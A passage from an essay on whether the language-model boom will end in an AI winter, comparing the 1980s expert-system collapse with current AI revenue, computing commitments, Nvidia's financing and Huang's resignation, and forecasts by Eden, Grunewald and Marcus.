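Companies paid for much of the next boom. It centred on expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. A rule might state that a computer with more than four disk drives needs a second controller. Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called R1 to work out which parts each minicomputer order needed. IBM, General Electric and General Motors also built expert systems for their own use. Senator puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985.

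The rules were expensive to collect. Engineers had to interview specialists, turn their answers into rules and revise the rules whenever the business changed, because the programs could not learn. The programs also gave unreliable answers to cases at the edge of what the rules covered.

Even a system that worked might save little, because it often handled only a small part of someone's job. Senator's example is medical diagnosis. If a doctor spends a tenth of her day on diagnosis and a program halves that time, she saves 5% of her day.

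Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. The Lisp machine industry, commonly estimated at half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987. Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations to far more customers, and Sparks (2024) notes in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that these did the same work for a fraction of the price, so customers who still wanted expert systems no longer needed special hardware.

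Government programmes shrank too. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent roughly $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, but from 1987 the agency sharply cut the programme's AI work and shifted its focus towards faster conventional computers. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and was meant to produce computers that reasoned with logic. It spent more than 50 billion yen, well below the sums first announced, and had little commercial success.

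Some researchers had warned that this could happen. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel discussed the possible "dark ages" of AI. Its chairman, Drew McDermott, described a worst case in which, within five years, the American military programme failed, the Japanese one made no progress and every AI start-up collapsed. Sparks credits Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky with a similar warning at the meeting and with the term "AI winter".

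The warning was right about the direction and roughly right about the date. But McDermott's worst case was too pessimistic about companies. Intellicorp, a leading seller of tools for building expert systems, did not sell its assets until 2019.

The technology also survived, and Senator describes how rule-based processing became an ordinary feature of databases from Oracle and other companies. Researchers kept working but often avoided the words "artificial intelligence" when they asked for money, so the end of the winter is hard to date. Senator puts it in the mid-1990s and Sparks in the early 2010s. The earlier date fits the research better, because statistical learning and web search were thriving well before 2010.

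### What is different about language models

Senator sees language models as another way of capturing human knowledge. Programmers wrote it into expert systems by hand, while language models learn it from text. Both technologies needed specialised hardware, and both booms greatly excited researchers. At AAAI's first conference, in 1980, eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. By Senator's count, papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in their titles rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

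Far more money is going into AI now than in 1985. Senator cites an estimate that corporate AI investment exceeded $252 billion in 2024, about 85 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. The two estimates may not count the same things, but no plausible difference in definition would explain so large a gap.

The hardware business is also stronger. Small firms sold Lisp machines mainly to research labs, whereas some of the world's richest companies make and buy today's AI chips, and these chips fit into ordinary computing systems.

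The way language models get their knowledge matters even more. An expert system for tax could not handle engine repair, so each new use meant paying for a new set of rules. One language model can attempt both jobs. But some of the old expense has returned because, as Kruer argues, a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised may have to write an exact specification of success for every job.

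Cheap substitutes could also hurt today's leading AI companies, as they hurt the makers of Lisp machines. According to the Israeli news site ynet, Pinterest cut the cost of some operations by more than 92% by training open models on its own data instead of paying for closed ones. If many customers did the same, the companies behind the best models could lose their income while AI use kept growing.

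Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding collapses, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He thinks slow deflation is the most likely outcome for language models, and he hopes for it. His paper deliberately leaves aside whether the models' technical problems can be solved, so it is more useful for understanding how booms end than for predicting how this one will.

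### A forecast of winter in 2023

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, William Eden predicted another AI winter in a Twitter thread. Erich Grunewald replied point by point in March 2023. He put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, defining one as a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. Grunewald worked on AI governance and disclosed that a winter would more or less put him out of a job.

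Eden first argued that language models were too unreliable and too hard to understand. He thought each extra nine of reliability would be much harder to achieve than the last, and that the parts of the economy where 99% is good enough don't create most of the value. Grunewald replied that AI always looks unreliable because people focus on its newest abilities while older ones become dependable. In an earlier test, GPT-3 had sorted none of 50 lists of ten numbers correctly. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five such lists, and it sorted all of them correctly.

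Five successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%, but later evidence supports Grunewald's general point. Nearly half of the well-known faults in the Stanford study of language models' quirks had almost disappeared by late 2026. Eden was right that models would stay unreliable on long tasks at the frontier. But people paid more for them than he expected, perhaps because programmers can check a model's code before using it.

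Eden also expected hardware to hold AI back. He thought computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold, which he didn't expect to be enough for transformative AI. Grunewald thought developers could go much further by spending more and finding better algorithms. For his own forecast, he assumed that the cost of a single training run would level off at $10 billion.

Limits on computing power have not stopped progress so far. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, they are now about 170 times as large as in March 2023. At that rate, developers could quickly use up a hundredfold increase, though this doesn't refute Eden, who was talking about the whole world's supply.

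The third disagreement was about profit. Eden cited estimates that a ChatGPT query cost three to ten times as much as a Google search, and expected language models to be useful mainly for cheap, low-risk work. Grunewald expected ChatGPT and many similar models to be profitable within one or two years. OpenAI was reportedly hoping then for $1 billion of revenue in 2024, and now expects about $35 billion for 2026, so Grunewald was right about demand. But OpenAI still makes large losses. Individual models may bring in more than they cost to run, as he expected, but not enough to pay for developing the next ones.

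Events so far favor Grunewald's view that an AI winter is unlikely, but his prediction has four years left to run and could still prove wrong. His main reason for doubting a winter was that the earlier ones followed a failure to produce impressive results. But even impressive results may earn too little to cover what companies have promised to spend, a danger that his argument leaves out and that has become more obvious since.

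### Revenue and commitments in December 2026

Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026.

OpenAI's growth has paused. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile article on a strongly slanted website, relays a Wall Street Journal report of 3 December, which puts OpenAI's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace) at about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. A $70 billion figure that circulated in September was apparently higher because it included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners.

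The same article suggests that competition explains part of the pause. On the routing service OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. A shift in spending from OpenAI to Anthropic is not evidence that customers are giving up on AI.

The table compares the two companies' finances, with further figures from ynet and from The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

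| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $35 billion expected in 2026 | $33.2 billion from January to September 2026 |
| Operating loss, third quarter | About $13.5 billion, including pay in shares | $567 million |
| Future spending on computing | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | Nearly $900 billion |
| Money raised this autumn | About $11 billion by early November, of $20 billion sought | More than $107 billion |

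If OpenAI's computing bill falls due over the four years from 2027 to 2030, it averages almost $190 billion a year. Revenue of $50 billion a year would cover just over a quarter of that. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If it meets that forecast, revenue would then have to grow about 40% a year for the four-year total to match the computing bill, which would leave nothing for salaries. If revenue only doubles in 2027, to $70 billion, it would have to grow more than 70% a year after that.

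OpenAI therefore depends on investors for now. According to ynet, the company expects to use up about $45 billion of cash this year and another $40 billion next year. It first tried to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. At the start of December, it was still struggling to complete the round.

Anthropic is in a better position. Its prospectus shows that its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year. In *Nvidia's comeback bet* (The Korea Times, 2026), the Associated Press nevertheless lists Anthropic among companies that burn cash quickly. Both could be true, because operating cash flow excludes spending on equipment and other investments.

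Larger companies are paying for most of the data centres. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JPMorgan projection that data centres would need about $700 billion of funding in 2026. JPMorgan thought the big technology companies' cash and the market for high-quality bonds could probably provide all of it. It expected the annual need to pass $1.4 trillion in 2030, more than those sources can currently supply.

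If data centres and their equipment last five years on average, $700 billion of investment costs $140 billion a year before interest, electricity or staff. Anthropic's revenue for nine months and OpenAI's for the whole year add up to about $68 billion. The comparison is rough, since the data centres also serve advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing, but it shows why investors want revenue to keep growing.

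Debt is also becoming more expensive. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.08% on 2 December, and that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week. Each extra percentage point adds $1 billion a year to the interest on $100 billion of debt. Amazon and Alphabet can afford that more easily than the "neoclouds", smaller companies that borrow to build data centres and rent them out.

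### Whether customers get their money's worth

Future revenue depends on whether AI helps the companies that buy it. The most widely quoted evidence is an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, which Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, and Senator both mention. The project looked for a measurable effect on profits, which a short trial may not show even if the AI saves staff time. The finding also dates from the summer of 2025, before agents could do several hours of programming work.

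In a more recent interview, Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, Marcus says that a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers found only limited productivity gains so far. Gains in programming, where the models are strongest, could still be large even if the average gain is limited.

Revenue is indirect evidence that customers find the tools useful, since most companies won't keep paying for something worthless. But some of the spending in early 2026 came from "tokenmaxxing", a fashion for using as much AI as possible. Marcus (2026) says in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* that the fashion is over. Spending driven by enthusiasm can stop much faster than spending on a tool that has replaced an older way of working.

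### Nvidia's fall and partial recovery

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training and running language models, also lends to and invests in its customers, an arrangement critics call circular financing. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a data-centre company, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody has yet paid to use the data centre. Both companies profit if customers come, but if they don't, Nvidia loses its investment and its future sales.

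*Investors worry the AI trade might lose Nvidia's largesse after Huang* (2026) puts Nvidia's financial commitments at $164.5 billion, including up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. It quotes a trader who uses Nvidia's nickname, the "Bank of AI". Nvidia has warned that it may not need all the computing capacity it has promised to buy.

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October. Late that month the New York Times reported on a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman suspected of spying for China. Huang resigned on 12 November. The Associated Press reports that between 9 November and the announcement of his return, Nvidia's shares lost a third of their value and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell more than 10% below its recent high. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, after President Trump lobbied for his return, and its shares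 rose 31.5% in a day.

By 1 December they were still about 34% below the record. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the November sell-off to circular financing, the leadership crisis and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* also cites doubts that AI will produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. These doubts were already hurting technology shares in October, before the scandal. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc* reports that the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $2 trillion that month, even as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised their spending plans.

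Nvidia's share price mostly shows what investors thought about its management and its willingness to keep financing the boom. It is poor evidence about the technology, because language models can't have become a third less useful in two weeks and then regained most of that usefulness when Huang came back. But it does show how much of the boom's financing depends on one company, or even one person. A few government agencies had a similar influence in the 1970s.

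Opposition to data centres could slow the boom even if investors stay enthusiastic. The Greek news site iefimerida, citing Axios, reports that 40 of 41 votes on data-centre measures in the midterm elections ended in rejection. It gives no details of the individual measures, so the figure is better evidence of widespread hostility than of how many projects will stop. Both earlier winters began because funders thought AI had achieved too little, whereas many voters now object to how its expansion affects the places where they live.

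### Marcus's case for a collapse

The day after Huang resigned, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the AI bubble seemed to be popping. He has warned since 2023 that companies using similar methods and data would have no lasting advantage over each other, so they would fight price wars and struggle to make a profit. Prices have fallen, and profits are still scarce. Development is also becoming more expensive, and the Claude 5.5 model family alone reportedly cost $10 billion.

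Marcus thinks many companies, especially neoclouds, depend on Nvidia's money and might not survive without it. While he was arguing this on television, the programme broke off for news that one of them, Nscale, was in trouble because it had overcommitted.

In *The AI bubble is all over now, baby*, Marcus also blames the technology. He argues that language models can't be reliable because they lack "world models", internal representations of how things work, and that this unreliability will limit profits. He accepts that the models may be improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

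Part of this argument has held up. Marcus predicted price wars and scarce profits in 2023, when many investors expected the opposite. He admits that high valuations lasted far longer than he expected. He was also too pessimistic about revenue. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), he wrote that generative AI was rumoured to earn only hundreds of millions of dollars a year and that the revenue might never come. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now earn at least 70 times as much.

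Events since 13 November have gone against his shorter-term predictions. He thought that Nvidia's troubles might endanger Anthropic's stock-market listing, and that the company would be lucky to reach a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Six days later, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about that much. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares ended their first day just above $97, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They dipped below $83 the following week, but by 1 December they had recovered to $110.76, which valued the company at about $2 trillion.

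Fast growth also makes the commitments look less reckless than they would in an ordinary business. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. At the average pace of those months, Anthropic would need about 20 years to earn the $900 billion it has promised to spend on computing. If revenue doubled every year from that level, it would need between three and four years. A fixed commitment is therefore a bet on growth, and that bet currently looks much safer for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

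The S&P 500 trades at about 17 times its companies' expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023, according to the Business Times. Optimists can cite this as evidence that the wider stock market is not especially expensive. But those expected earnings depend partly on Nvidia's sales to customers that it helps to finance. If those sales fell, stocks would prove more expensive relative to actual earnings than the ratio suggests.

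Marcus's link between reliability and profit is harder to judge. Unreliability has not stopped models from bringing in tens of billions of dollars, but it may still limit profits, because customers who have to check a model's work will pay less for it than for a dependable substitute for staff. However, computing costs are so high that developers would lose money even if every answer were right. The link can be tested more fairly when a developer stops increasing its spending and has to cover its costs with revenue from its models.

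### Crashes, research funding and progress

A fall in a company's share price makes it harder to sell new shares or borrow, but doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. A crash would therefore hurt the neoclouds and OpenAI long before it stopped Alphabet from building data centres. Anthropic could keep spending for some time on the money it has just raised.

Research funding can also fall without a crash. Governments may cut grants because they prefer other projects, as DARPA did in the 1970s, or companies may move their researchers from long-term questions to products. Language models depend less on public money than earlier AI did, but that money still supports much of the university research that might produce an alternative to them.

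A technology can keep progressing even if a market crash bankrupts some of the companies building it. Between 2000 and 2002 the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value, yet the internet kept spreading, partly over cables laid by companies that had gone bankrupt. Data centres would also survive their owners' bankruptcy, and a buyer could rent out the chips more cheaply. But chips wear out and become obsolete faster than cables, so they would stay useful for years rather than decades.

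A large cut in funding would still slow the trend. Suppose a developer's computing power has been growing fourfold a year, most recently from 1 unit to 4. If the developer then halves its purchases from 3 units a year to 1.5, it will have 5.5 units after a year, only 38% more. If algorithms keep improving fourfold a year, effective computing power will grow 5.5-fold that year instead of 16-fold.

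If the time horizon depends on effective computing as assumed earlier, it would then double about every 6 months instead of every 3.6. The wait until models complete 99.9% of 40-hour tasks would be about five to nine years instead of three to five. Progress would be much slower than now but about as fast as METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months.

That is probably too optimistic, because algorithms would also improve more slowly, especially if companies short of money laid off researchers. Slower progress could then discourage investors further. Sparks describes earlier AI winters as a chain reaction of this kind, in which pessimism led to funding cuts and the cuts slowed research. Revenue from paying customers could interrupt it, because a developer that stopped training larger models could keep selling its existing ones for a while, depending on how soon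 a cheaper competitor caught up.
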